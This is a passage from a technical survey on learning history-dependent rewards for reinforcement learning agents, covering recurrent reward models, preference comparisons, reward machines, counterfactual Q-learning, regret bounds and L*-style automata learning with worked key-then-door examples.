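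Lunar Lander was also hard to train on. Early and colleagues report in an appendix that many runs of the LSTM models got stuck at a return error of about 2.1, close to the memoryless network's. These runs tended to predict more negative rewards. Knowing that all the true rewards were positive, the researchers changed the head's output function to discourage negative ones, which helped but did not solve the problem. They then reported the best five of the ten runs, ranked by error on the true rewards. Someone working with human labels would not have the true rewards, but could instead discard runs with a high return error, which would catch most of the same failures.

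The source of the Lunar Lander data raises a similar difficulty. An agent acting at random almost never lands the craft and takes off again, so the researchers reused 9,762 trajectories from agents they had trained on the oracle. In practice, an agent would have to discover such behaviour while the reward model was still learning, and they leave this joint training to future work.

To imitate unreliable labels, Early and colleagues swapped the returns of randomly chosen trajectories in the four navigation tasks. The skip-connection LSTM usually still performed best of the networks. Except for reward error on Timer, it did as badly as the memoryless network with perfect labels only after at least 30% of its labels were swapped. This is encouraging, but random swaps are a mild test, because a judge who consistently overrates a certain kind of trajectory introduces a pattern that a recurrent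 network could learn as though it were part of the task.

### Training agents on the learned reward

To train an agent, the program resets the LSTM's hidden state to ĥ₀ at the start of each episode. After every action, the LSTM updates this state and passes it to the agent along with the reward.

Early and colleagues used the oracle reward to score the resulting agents. They also trained agents directly on the oracle reward, with and without access to the oracle's hidden state. Agents without the hidden state did poorly even though their reward was exactly right. Among the learned models, the skip-connection LSTM produced the best agents.

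The differences were clearest on Lunar Lander. Agents trained with any of the three LSTM designs learned to land and stay on the pad, but only those trained with the skip-connection LSTM reliably learned to take off and hover. They earned up to about 200 in reward for hovering, while the others almost never earned any.

On Timer and Lunar Lander, agents trained with the skip-connection LSTM scored higher than agents with full access to the oracle. A map of the learned reward suggests why this happened on Lunar Lander. The oracle gives the same reward everywhere in the hover zone, but the learned reward is higher in the upper half, where the craft is less likely to drop out of the zone. The learned reward is also slightly negative near the edges of the screen, where the craft could leave and end the episode, and a funnel-shaped region of intermediate reward leads up from the pad. These differences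 from the oracle are errors, but they guide the agent well.

Early and colleagues also suggest that the learned hidden state is easier for an agent to use than the oracle's. On Timer, the learned state moves along a curve as time passes and changes fastest around step 50, when the treasure becomes valuable. The scale of the hidden state may also matter. In both tasks where the learned model outperformed the oracle, the oracle's hidden state is a raw count of steps, which reaches 100 on Timer and 50 on Lunar Lander. In the other three tasks, it never exceeds 1. Neural networks often learn slowly when one input is much larger than the rest, and an LSTM's outputs always lie between −1 and 1. Rescaling the oracle's counter would make the comparison fairer.

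Errors in a learned reward can also do harm. On Key, when the researchers made an agent wait in the treasure zone without the key, the hidden state of their best model drifted until the model began to give reward as if the agent had the key. This probably happened because such behaviour was rare in the training data.

### Replacing return labels with comparisons

A return label for Key gives a trajectory an absolute score, such as 43. People find it easier to say which of two trajectories is better. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) attribute this partly to memory, because a judge giving absolute scores has to keep a scale in mind, and the scale tends to shift over time.

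Switching to comparisons changes only the last stage of the model. The network still computes Ĝ for each trajectory. If the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂, the Bradley-Terry loss for that comparison is

−log σ(Ĝ(τ₁) − Ĝ(τ₂)),

where σ is the logistic function. With return labels, the training signal for a trajectory is proportional to the error Ĝ − G. With comparisons, the loss pushes the preferred return up and the other one down, each with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer. If the model already gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.731, the force is 0.269. In both cases the signal passes back through every step's reward and hidden state. Early and colleagues mention such a loss as future work, and Kim and colleagues used it to train the LSTM in their comparison of reward models.

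Comparisons leave out some of the information in return labels, most obviously the overall level of the returns. If key-then-door trajectories had returns of 5 and 6 instead of 0 and 1, a Bradley-Terry judge would have the same preference probabilities. When trajectories have equal length, this shift could come from adding a constant to the reward at every step. A recurrent model can also add the whole shift at the first step, so comparisons don't determine the level even when lengths differ.

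The level of the reward can affect behaviour when an agent can end an episode early. In Lunar Lander, the episode stops if the craft leaves the screen. Subtracting 1 from every step's reward does not change comparisons between trajectories of equal length, but it may make leaving the screen the best option.

The scale is also less certain. It can be inferred from how often the judge makes mistakes if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but if the judge never makes mistakes, only the order can be inferred. The loss then keeps falling as the predicted difference grows, from 0.313 for a difference of 1 to 0.049 for a difference of 3. When Bewley and colleagues estimate returns from comparisons, they fix the offset and scale by convention, shifting the estimates so that either the lowest or the highest is zero and rescaling them so that their standard deviation equals the average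 trajectory length.

Ratings are a compromise between the two kinds of label. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated clips of simulated behaviour. The researchers trained a reward function on each participant's ratings, then used it to train agents. They limited clips to 200 steps because 50 steps were too few to judge the behaviour and much longer clips are harder for reward-learning methods. This trade-off is more severe for history-dependent rewards, because a clip must show both the key and the door to be informative about them.

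### Human labels and longer memories

Early and colleagues note that human labels are usually less informative, scarcer, and more error-prone than the exact returns they trained on, but they tested only the effect of errors. Their tasks are also small, with at most eight observed numbers per step and no images. Someone who doesn't know what the judge remembers can't be sure that two hidden numbers are enough.

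Kim and colleagues trained an LSTM on human comparisons, with the mixed results described earlier, but unlike Early and colleagues, they gave the policies only the current state and not the LSTM's hidden state. Agents trained on a perfect reward also did badly without the hidden state, so those scores may understate what a recurrent reward model can do. Kim and colleagues' own transformer has no hidden state to pass on. It computes each reward from a window of recent steps, so a key collected before the window begins doesn't affect the reward.

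People can also supply comparisons within a single trajectory. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the training data are episodes in which people marked moments as positive or negative. The model learns a utility for the trajectory up to any given time. Training compares two moments from the same episode. If all the marks between them are positive, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the later utility above the earlier one, and if all are negative, it does the reverse. If there are no marks between them, a squared penalty pulls the two utilities together.

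This gives the learner much more information about where the credit belongs. In "okodo", a judge would mark the visit to the door as positive, so U must rise between the third and fourth steps. In "odoko", the judge would mark nothing, so U should stay level. A single return label for each string doesn't contain this information. The drawback is that people must react to particular moments, and someone who marks the key as progress will produce a different U from someone who marks only the door.

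*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) derives similar comparisons from moments when a person steps in to correct a robot. One version assumes that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until the correction, so every earlier moment ranks above every later one. The other, based on the peak-end rule, assumes that the value rises to a peak before it drops. Nobody labels the peak, so the algorithm alternates between estimating where it was and refitting the value function. Both versions rely on a guess about why people intervene, and the assumption of steady decline would be wrong for a robot that performs well until a sudden mistake.

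Other recent work scores a path as a whole. For robot navigation, *CHOP* (2026) fitted such a reward to human comparisons, and the reward predicted 83% of the choices in a held-out test set. This accuracy is good evidence that the reward matches human judgement, but it doesn't by itself show that the judgements depended on history.

State-space models are a possible alternative to LSTMs for long episodes. In their simplest form, they update the hidden state linearly, hₖ = Ahₖ₋₁ + Bxₖ, and their running time grows linearly with sequence length. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) uses one inside the agent. The same kind of update could replace δ̂ in a reward model.

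Whichever network computes it, a wrong hidden state limits what more labels can achieve. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a related problem, in which the hidden state is part of the environment. The learner first estimates how that state evolves, uses the estimate to infer probabilities for the hidden state along each trajectory, and then fits a Bradley-Terry reward to those probabilities. Their bound on the error in the reward has one part that shrinks as comparisons accumulate and another that comes from errors in the inferred hidden state. Additional comparisons don't reduce the second part. (A third part comes from a correction that keeps the estimate stable.)

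The bound also requires old mistakes about the hidden state to fade. Roughly, the possible next states from any two hidden states must overlap enough. Key-then-door fails this condition, because an agent with a key keeps it and an agent without one doesn't acquire it by waiting. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner may still succeed. But if the model misses the agent picking up the key, later steps won't correct the mistake until the agent picks up another key.

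## Reward machines and how a policy is trained on them

An LSTM's weights don't show how it determines whether the agent has the key. A reward machine makes the rule explicit through a short list of states and a table that gives the next state and reward for each state and kind of event. People can check the table by eye. A training algorithm can also list every state the machine could be in and so reuse experience.

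### The formal definition

A reward machine reads propositions, such as "the agent is at the door", instead of raw states. A labelling function L takes one step in the environment, from state s by action a to state s′, and returns the set of propositions that are true of it. In the definition of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the machine itself consists of:

- a finite set of states U, including a starting state u₀;
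- a transition function δᵤ, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the set of true propositions;
- a reward function δᵣ;
- optionally, some terminal states, which end the episode.

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ returns a number for each machine state and set of propositions. In the general version, each machine state has its own reward function over s, a and s′, so the reward can also depend on, for example, how much force a robot applies.

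Key-then-door needs two propositions, k and d, and the symbol o stands for the empty set. The strings so far have one symbol per step, but a set can contain both propositions, so the designer must also decide what happens when k and d occur in the same step. The table below adds this case to the earlier table of hidden states and requires the door to come strictly after the key. Each cell gives the next state and the reward.

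| Machine state | Neither (o) | Key only (k) | Door only (d) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no key | u₀, 0 | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 | u₁, 0 |
| u₁: key held | u₁, 0 | u₁, 0 | u₂, 1 | u₂, 1 |
| u₂: done | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 |

On the string "odkod", the machine starts in u₀ and stays there for the first two steps. The early visit to the door earns no reward. The third step moves it to u₁, the fourth leaves it there, and the fifth moves it to u₂ with a reward of 1.

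The number of columns doubles with each added proposition. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' standard test world, an agent fetches coffee and mail in an office. This world has eight propositions, so there are 256 possible sets of them. Designers avoid writing out every set by putting conditions on the transitions, such as "at the office and not on a decoration".

This table assigns rewards to transitions, so it describes a Mealy machine. In a Moore machine, the output depends only on the current state. If the outputs are rewards, a Moore version of key-then-door needs a fourth state that outputs 1 and lasts one step. If the output is the value of the trajectory so far, three states are enough, with outputs 0, 0 and 1.

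### Training on the product

The pairs (s, u) replace the earlier pairs (s, h) and are the states of the product of the environment and the machine. The office world is a 12-by-9 grid, so its product with a three-state machine has 108 × 3 = 324 states.

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that works on this product. It stores a number q(s, u, a) for each pair and action, which estimates the discounted return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. After a step that brings reward r and leads to (s′, u′), it updates the estimate:

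q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)].

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards its new target.

Plain Q-learning wastes experience here. An agent that finds the door without the key learns only that the door is worth nothing without the key. It has to find the door again with the key to learn that the door is worth something then.

Toro Icarte and colleagues fix this with what they call counterfactual experiences. After each real step from s to s′, the program looks up what the machine would have done from each of its states and makes a Q-learning update for each.

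Suppose the agent has no key and steps right onto the door. All estimates are still zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. This one step produces three updates.

| Machine state before the step | Next machine state | Reward | New value of q(s, u, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (the real one) | u₀ | 0 | 0 |
| u₁ | u₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| u₂ | u₂ | 0 | 0 |

The agent has never held a key, but it now estimates a value of 0.5 for making this move with one. If it later enters the same cell from the left, again without a key, the update for u₁ sets the value of that step to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. By the time the agent first picks up the key, its value estimates may already lead it to the door.

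The invented updates are valid only if the machine's state, like the hidden state earlier, doesn't affect the environment. If an agent without the key bumped into a locked door, replaying that step from u₁ would wrongly teach it that the door blocks it even when it has the key. When this condition holds, Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with counterfactual experiences converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

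The method beat ordinary training on the product in all their experiments. In one, a simulated cheetah-like robot earned a reward for each lap between two points. It learned to run about nine laps per episode with counterfactual experiences, while the same learning algorithm without them was no better than random after 30 million steps.

The gain depends on the agent doing something useful for one machine state while it is in another. In a second task, the robot had to pass a row of points and earned the large reward only at the last one. Replayed steps then rarely contained any new reward, and performance was unreliable. A hierarchical method did better on this task by learning a separate policy for each transition of the reward machine. But each policy completes its own transition as fast as possible, so the agent fetches coffee from the nearest coffee machine even if using another would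 make the whole trip to the office shorter.

### How much more experience a machine requires

The product is larger than the environment, but theoretical work shows that the agent can avoid most of a proportional increase in the experience it needs to learn.

One measure of learning speed is regret, the total shortfall in expected return during training compared with an optimal policy. An algorithm that treats the product as an ordinary environment cannot guarantee regret below the order of √(HMOAT), where H is the length of an episode, M the number of machine states, O the number of environment states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps.

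Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, prove a bound whose main term is √(HOAT), up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the number of machine states. For deterministic machines, this matches the best rate any algorithm can achieve. The previous best bound, by Bourel and colleagues (2023), was H√(OAT), which is about seven times larger for episodes of 50 steps.

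The improvement comes from pooling data across machine states. Lin and Zhang assume that the agent knows the machine, so it only has to learn how the environment moves from state to state. Every visit to a cell helps with this, whatever state the machine is in. Their algorithm encourages exploration with a bonus based only on uncertainty about the next environment state.

Their result also covers probabilistic reward machines, which Dohmen, Topper and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. In these machines, the same event can lead to different next states. For example, the item a warehouse robot comes to collect might not be ready 20% of the time.

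The main term dominates only when T is at least about H³O³A². For the office world with four actions and 50-step episodes, that is 2.5 trillion steps. The bound is therefore a better guide to how training time scales than to how long any particular agent will need.

Lin and Zhang also consider an agent that explores before it knows the reward. They bound the number of episodes it needs to collect enough data to find a near-optimal policy for any history-dependent reward. This would suit a reward learned afterwards from comparisons. However, they assume a planner that can find a good policy for any reward it receives, and for arbitrary history-dependent rewards, finding one is a large part of the difficulty.

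Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, drop the assumption that the agent knows the machine's transition probabilities, though the agent still sees the current machine state. They study tasks that never end and measure performance by average reward per step. One of their regret bounds is of order D√((M²E + O²A)T), where D is the product's diameter, roughly the number of steps needed to travel between the two states hardest to connect, and E is the largest number of labels that matter in any machine state. A comparable general-purpose algorithm has a bound of D√(M²O²AT), in which the machine and environment sizes multiply instead of adding. For the office world with M = 3 and E = 2, the second bound is about three times the first.

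*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) gives a different kind of guarantee for its algorithm, QR-Max. With high probability, the number of steps on which QR-Max follows a policy more than ε worse than optimal grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. QR-Max builds on R-Max, an older algorithm that treats anything it hasn't tried often enough as leading to the highest possible reward, which leads it to explore those options.

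QR-Max keeps separate counts for the environment and the machine. Trapasso and colleagues required 39 tries of each action in each environment state in their experiments, but only one observation of each machine transition, because the machines were deterministic. For the office world, with 108 environment states, four actions and a three-state machine, QR-Max therefore needs 108 × 4 × 39 + 108 × 3 = 17,172 observations. R-Max on the product of the environment and the machine would need 108 × 3 × 4 × 39 = 50,544.

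The table shows the average number of steps to reach an optimal policy in three grid worlds. A policy counted as optimal once a statistical test on 10,000 episodes per policy could not distinguish it from one computed with full knowledge of the environment.

| Algorithm | 10 × 10 grid | 12 × 9 office | 15 × 15 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with counterfactual experiences | 162,040 | 225,140 | 9,910,340 |
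| R-Max on the product | 49,759 | 272,080 | 82,000 |
| QR-Max, machine's transitions unknown | 14,483 | 24,222 | 20,150 |
| QR-Max, machine known | 4,150 | 3,125 | 5,630 |

In the maze, delivering coffee from the nearer coffee machine earns a reward of 1, while delivering it from the farther one earns 1,000. Q-learning spent most of its training delivering coffee from the nearer one. These worlds are small enough to list every state, but a robot with a camera would need an approximation. QR-Max also requires the agent to observe the reward machine's current state, which is only possible if someone has already built the reward machine.

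### Learning the machine from observed rewards

An agent that receives a numerical reward at every step can infer the reward machine during training if nobody has written it down. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method. The agent starts with a guess at the machine and trains on the product. Whenever the rewards in an episode differ from the machine's predictions, the agent stores the episode's labels and rewards as a counterexample. It then replaces the guess with the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in every stored episode.

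To find the smallest machine, the program tries machines with one state, then two, and so on. For each size, it writes a logical formula that has a solution exactly when a machine of that size fits the data, and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for such solutions. Choosing the smallest machine prevents the program from memorising the episodes. However, deciding whether a machine of a given size exists is NP-complete, so the search can become very slow.

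Three short episodes show how informative step-by-step rewards are. Suppose the agent sees "dkd" with rewards 0, 0, 1, then "kdd" with 0, 1, 0, and "kdkd" with 0, 1, 0, 0. A reward machine with one state cannot produce these rewards, because the door (d) sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes 0.

Two states fail as well. The first episode shows that the door pays nothing in the starting state, and the second shows that it pays after a key, so the key must lead to the other state. After "kd", the machine is in one of these two states. If it is back at the start, the next key would make the door pay again, which contradicts the third episode. If it is still in the other state, the next door would pay, which contradicts the second. The data therefore require at least three states, which is the correct number. (They don't yet determine every transition. None of them includes an o, for example.)

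However, all three strings have a total reward of 1, so a judge who compares them is indifferent between every pair. A machine that gives every string the same return fits those comparisons perfectly. Comparisons don't show when the reward arrived, so the learner has to recover the timing by contrasting many different trajectories. The next section describes how to choose good comparisons.

Xu and colleagues prove that their method converges to an optimal policy if episodes last at least 2^(O+1) × (M + 1) − 1 steps, which is about 2.6 × 10³³ for the office world with three machine states. Much shorter episodes can be enough. In their office experiments, with episodes of 1,000 steps, the method found optimal policies within 150,000 steps, while two baselines reached only 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000. These experiments used a faster heuristic that merges states and doesn't always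 find the smallest machine, so the proof doesn't cover them.

The machine learned in one driving task differed from the true one, but the two gave the same outputs for every sequence of labels that could occur in that environment. Data from one environment cannot distinguish such machines, although they may behave differently in another.

Exact fitting fails when rewards are noisy because the machine has to reproduce random variation as if it were part of the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* therefore adapts the search to find the smallest machine with random rewards. Dohmen and colleagues give an algorithm for the case where the transitions are random instead, and prove that it converges.

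### Letting a known automaton make the comparisons

*RLAF* (reinforcement learning from automaton feedback; Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order. It starts with a finite automaton that describes the task, uses the automaton to compare trajectories, and fits a reward to the comparisons. The aim is to avoid choosing numerical rewards by hand, since the automaton is only needed to determine which of two trajectories is closer to completing the task.

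It does so by scoring each trajectory. The main rule is

score(τ) = w₁N(τ) − w₂D(τ),

where N is the number of subgoals completed in the right order, D is the distance from the final position to the next subgoal, and w₁ is much larger than w₂. With weights of 100 and 1, an agent that has the key and stops five cells from the door scores 95. An agent that stops at the door without the key, seven cells from it, scores −7.

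The second rule sums a value for each automaton transition along the trajectory. Each value is the average Q-value of the steps that triggered the transition, taken from an agent already trained on the same task in a simpler environment. Alinejad and colleagues also combine the two rules.

They then fit a reward r̂((s, u), a) with a ranking loss. If τ₁ scores higher than τ₂, the loss is max(0, m − (R̂(τ₁) − R̂(τ₂))), where R̂ is the discounted sum of the learned rewards and m is a margin. The static version fits the reward once, on random trajectories, and then trains the policy. The dynamic version alternates between fitting the reward and training the policy. Unlike the recurrent models of the previous section, the learned reward takes the automaton's state u as an input, so it doesn't have to learn what to remember.

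The tests covered six tasks with ordered subgoals. Four are grid worlds, such as one where the agent must collect a key, a sword and a shield before fighting a dragon. The other two involve a vehicle with limited energy on hilly ground and a warehouse robot whose state is described by 12 numbers. On the vehicle and robot tasks, both versions earned more reward per training step than all the baselines, which included a reward machine and a hand-written reward. The dynamic version was the most efficient in two of the grid worlds, and both versions were competitive in the other two.

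The distance term probably explains part of why a reward fitted to an automaton's comparisons could beat a reward taken directly from the automaton. The reward-machine baseline received +1 for progress and −0.1 per step, with no information about the distance to the next subgoal.

In a separate test of the transition-value scores on 200 trajectories from the dragon task, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward earned. In a second test, a trained policy continued from the end of 200 partial trajectories. It completed the task 94% of the time after high-scoring trajectories and 73% after low-scoring ones.

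Alinejad and colleagues also prove that the learned policy is close to optimal for the true objective R*, under four assumptions:

- Whenever the automaton prefers one trajectory, its true return is higher by at least a fixed amount.
- Some reward on the product can reproduce the true ordering.
- Training makes the learned return numerically close to the true one on most trajectories.
- The agent tries every action in every product state infinitely often.

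The first assumption excludes key-then-door as defined here. Two trajectories that never reach the key are both worth 0, but the score prefers the one that ends nearer to it. To satisfy the assumption, the true objective would also have to value partial progress. The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which the ranking loss doesn't ensure. Once the return of every preferred trajectory exceeds that of the other by at least the margin m, doubling all the rewards leaves the loss at zero but moves the returns away from their true values.

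### Where the propositions come from

Every method in this section needs a labelling function. In a grid world it is a list of cells, but on a real robot it may be a vision system that has to recognise a key. The recurrent models of Early and colleagues don't need one because they take raw states as input.

No amount of data can make up for a missing proposition that the reward depends on. If the labels record the door but not the key, the trajectories "okod" and "oood" have identical labels but different rewards, and no reward machine of any size can produce both rewards. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), which studies agents with uncertain beliefs about the labels, warns that the search for a consistent machine may then continue through larger and larger ones.

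Because important events are rare, even an accurate detector can produce many false detections relative to true ones. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the office world, where two of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, both in cells with coffee and in cells without it. Over 10,800 evenly spread visits, it would detect coffee correctly 198 times and falsely 106 times, so the probability that a detection is correct is only 0.65. For a single key on the same grid, the probability would be 0.48.

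Parac and colleagues therefore keep the probabilities. They draw several possible label sequences from each noisy episode and search for a machine, trading off its size against a penalty for each sequence it fails to explain. The machine can leave implausible sequences unexplained, whereas Xu and colleagues' method would have to fit them all. During training, the agent maintains a probability for each machine state. The agent performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines and better than a recurrent policy. The method assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded.

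*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) learns the propositions as well as the machine. It treats both the labels of the environment's states and the machine's transitions as unknowns in one SAT problem. The main constraints come from pairs of trajectories that must lead to different machine states, such as when an expert in the same cell heads for the door after one trajectory and for the key after the other. The approach builds on methods that infer a machine from an expert's behaviour, such as *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025). The learned propositions have no names, so someone still has to work out what each label means, such as "key", by examining which states share it.

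## Learning a reward machine by asking for comparisons

The strings "dkd", "kdd" and "kdkd" are all worth 1, so a learner learns nothing about the key by comparing them. A learner that chooses its own comparisons can avoid such pairs. For instance, it can request a comparison of "kd" with "dd", and that one answer is enough to show that the key matters.

In this approach, called active automata learning, a program called the learner questions a teacher who knows the value of every sequence, and uses the answers to reconstruct the finite-state machine that produces those values. In the classic algorithm, L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, the learner asks for the values of single sequences. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) adapts L* into an algorithm called REMAP, in which the learner asks which of two sequences is better.

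### How L* works

L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query is a request for the value of one sequence. In Angluin's version, that value is either yes or no. An equivalence query checks whether a complete machine is right. If it is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a sequence whose value the machine gets wrong.

The learner records the answers in a table. Each row represents a prefix, the start of a trajectory, and each column represents a suffix, a possible continuation. Each cell holds the value of its row's prefix followed by its column's suffix. If two prefixes have different rows, they must lead to different states, because some suffix gives them different values. If their rows are equal, the learner provisionally assumes that they lead to the same state.

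Some prefixes form a core that supplies the machine's states. The table also has a row for every one-step extension of a core prefix, and these rows supply the transitions. Before it builds a machine, the learner makes two checks:

- The table is closed if the row of every extension matches the row of some core prefix. If one doesn't, a transition leads to a state that is missing from the core, so the learner adds that extension to the core.
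- The table is consistent if core prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same extra step. If they don't, they were different states after all, and the learner adds a suffix that tells them apart.

For key-then-door, let the machine output the value of the trajectory so far. L* starts with the empty prefix, written ε, its extensions k, d and o, and the empty suffix. All four strings have value 0, so the table passes both checks, and the first machine has one state that always outputs 0. The teacher rejects it with the counterexample "kd", which has value 1.

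The learner adds "k" and "kd" to the core, and the table is no longer consistent. The rows of ε and "k" are equal, but one more step to the door turns ε into "d", worth 0, and "k" into "kd", worth 1. The learner therefore adds the suffix d, which produces this table:

| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by d |
|---|---|---|
| ε (core) | 0 | 0 |
| k (core) | 0 | 1 |
| kd (core) | 1 | 1 |
| d, o | 0 | 0 |
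| kk, ko | 0 | 1 |
| kdk, kdd, kdo | 1 | 1 |

The core now has three different rows, which correspond to "no key", "key held" and "done". The lower rows give the transitions. For example, "ko" has the same row as "k", so doing something else while holding the key doesn't change the state. The teacher accepts this machine. The run took 17 membership queries, one for each distinct string in the table, and two equivalence queries.

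L* always finds the smallest correct machine. *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (2025) restates Angluin's theorem that L* runs in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

### From values to variables

REMAP puts a variable in each cell of its table to stand for the unknown value, because comparing "kd" with "d" doesn't reveal that they are worth 1 and 0. It stores the teacher's answers as constraints on the variables, such as v₅ > v₂.

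The learner needs the relative order of every pair of strings in the table. For 17 strings there are 136 pairs, but a sorting algorithm can order the strings with far fewer comparisons. REMAP sorts the new strings with randomised quicksort, which picks one string at random, splits the others into groups by comparing them with it, and repeats this within each group. REMAP then merges the result into the sorted list from earlier rounds. Each comparison is a preference query to the teacher, who answers which string is better or that they are equal.

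After sorting, REMAP unifies the variables by replacing those of any two strings the teacher calls equal with a single variable. Without this step, no two rows would ever match, and the closedness and consistency checks would be meaningless. After unification, the table contains at most as many variables as there are possible outputs.

Once the table passes both checks, the learner builds a machine from it as L* does, except that the machine's outputs are still variables. Hsiung and colleagues call this a symbolic hypothesis. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions, then assigns each variable an allowed output. The learner submits the resulting machine in an equivalence query, and the teacher returns any counterexample with its true value.

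The first rounds of key-then-door look like this:

1. The teacher says that ε, "k", "d" and "o" are all equal, so their four variables become one, x. The symbolic machine has a single state with output x. Nothing yet constrains x except that it must be 0 or 1. Suppose the solver picks 0.
2. The teacher rejects this machine with "kd" and says that it is worth 1. The learner adds "k" and "kd" to the core, which brings six new strings into the table. Sorting puts "kd", "kdk", "kdd" and "kdo" above the rest. They share a new variable y, with y > x and y = 1.
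3. The table is inconsistent for the same reason as before, since ε and "k" both have the row x, but one more d gives x in one case and y in the other. The learner adds the suffix d and sorts the seven new strings.
4. The core rows are now (x, x), (x, y) and (y, y). The symbolic machine has three states with outputs x, x and y. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, and the teacher accepts the machine.

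If the solver had picked 1 in the first step, the teacher could have replied that ε is worth 0, and the run would have taken three equivalence queries instead of two.

With only two possible outputs, comparing ε with each of the other 16 strings would be enough. Quicksort may need somewhat more comparisons, depending on which strings it picks as pivots. In this example, the comparisons alone determine the states and transitions, and the reward values come from the list of allowed outputs and the counterexamples.

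### Guarantees

REMAP terminates because every counterexample forces progress of one of two kinds. Either it reveals the true value of a variable whose value the learner did not yet know for certain, or it forces the next machine to have at least one more state. The learner starts with one state and no known values. If the smallest correct machine has n states, Hsiung and colleagues therefore bound the number of equivalence queries by

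n + (number of possible outputs) − 1.

For key-then-door, this is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The final machine is also the smallest correct one, because any two of its states have different rows, so no correct machine could merge them.

The number of comparisons depends on the size of the table. If the longest counterexample has m steps, the table never has more than

(n + m(n + outputs − 1)) × (1 + symbols) × n

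distinct strings. With n = 3, two outputs, three symbols and counterexamples of two steps, this is 132, although the run above needed only 17. For a fixed set of symbols and outputs, the table grows in proportion to mn², and sorting it takes on the order of mn² ln(mn²) comparisons.

A learner can avoid the factor m when the teacher reveals values directly. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a version of L* for Moore machines in which the number of queries grows only logarithmically with m. Such algorithms search a counterexample for the one suffix that exposes the mistake, whereas REMAP adds every prefix to the table. The search mainly requires checking whether certain strings have the same value as the counterexample, so a learner that asks for comparisons could probably use it too.

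The number of comparisons also depends on the number of symbols, and every possible set of true propositions is a symbol. The office world has 256 such sets, so the first table would contain 257 strings, and the learner would need at least 256 comparisons before it could propose its first machine.

An equivalence query asks the teacher to compare two machines, which is impossible if the teacher doesn't have one. Hsiung and colleagues therefore give a second version, in which the teacher draws random sequences and checks whether the proposed machine gives each the right value. Let ε now be the largest acceptable share of wrong values and δ the largest acceptable chance of missing that target. The kth equivalence query then needs

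(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + k ln 2)

samples, rounded up. With both set to 0.05, the first query needs 74 samples, and each later one needs about 14 more. Four queries need at most 380 in total. Computer scientists call a result of this kind "probably approximately correct".

The approximation depends on which sequences the teacher draws. In their experiments, Hsiung and colleagues drew lengths from a distribution with an average of five steps and made every symbol equally likely. Suppose a trajectory were worth 1 only after five deliveries, each a key followed by a door. Under this distribution, about 0.5% of strings of k, d and o contain five deliveries, so 74 samples would miss all of them 71% of the time. If the learner's first machine always outputs 0, the learner would then stop with that machine, which meets the 5% target but never rewards the five deliveries.

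*A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) makes the same limit explicit in computer-checked proofs about its implementation of L*. The proofs of termination and minimality hold for a teacher that tests random words, but the proof of correctness requires a teacher that finds a counterexample whenever one exists.

### Experiments with simulated teachers

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks for which other researchers had already written reward machines. Four are from the office world and ten are from CraftWorld, a grid world in which an agent collects materials and makes tools in a certain order while avoiding hazards. A program acted as the teacher. It answered each preference query by running both sequences through the true machine and comparing the outputs.

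REMAP ran 100 times on each task. With exact equivalence queries, it recovered the right machine every time, as the proof guarantees. With sampled queries, the recovery rate rose to 1 on all 14 tasks as the teacher tested more samples per query. A machine counted as recovered if it agreed with the true one on every sequence in a test set of about 35,000 to 24.6 million sequences, depending on the task.

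They also trained policies on the learned machines, using Q-learning with counterfactual experiences. These policies earned less reward per step on average than policies trained on the true machines, but the gap went to 0 as the number of samples grew.

With exact equivalence queries, the number of comparisons closely followed 0.2114 N ln N, where N is the number of distinct strings in the final table. That is about 1,460 comparisons for 1,000 strings and 19,500 for 10,000. L* would need exactly N membership queries, so the increase is modest, at between one and two comparisons per string for tables of this size. It is probably small because these tasks have few distinct outputs, so many comparisons end in a tie, and tied strings need no further sorting. The 700 human comparisons per task that Christiano and colleagues collected would be enough for a table of about 530 strings.

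All of these results use a teacher that never makes a mistake, so they show that the algorithm works as intended but not how well it would work with a human teacher.

### What the teacher has to get right

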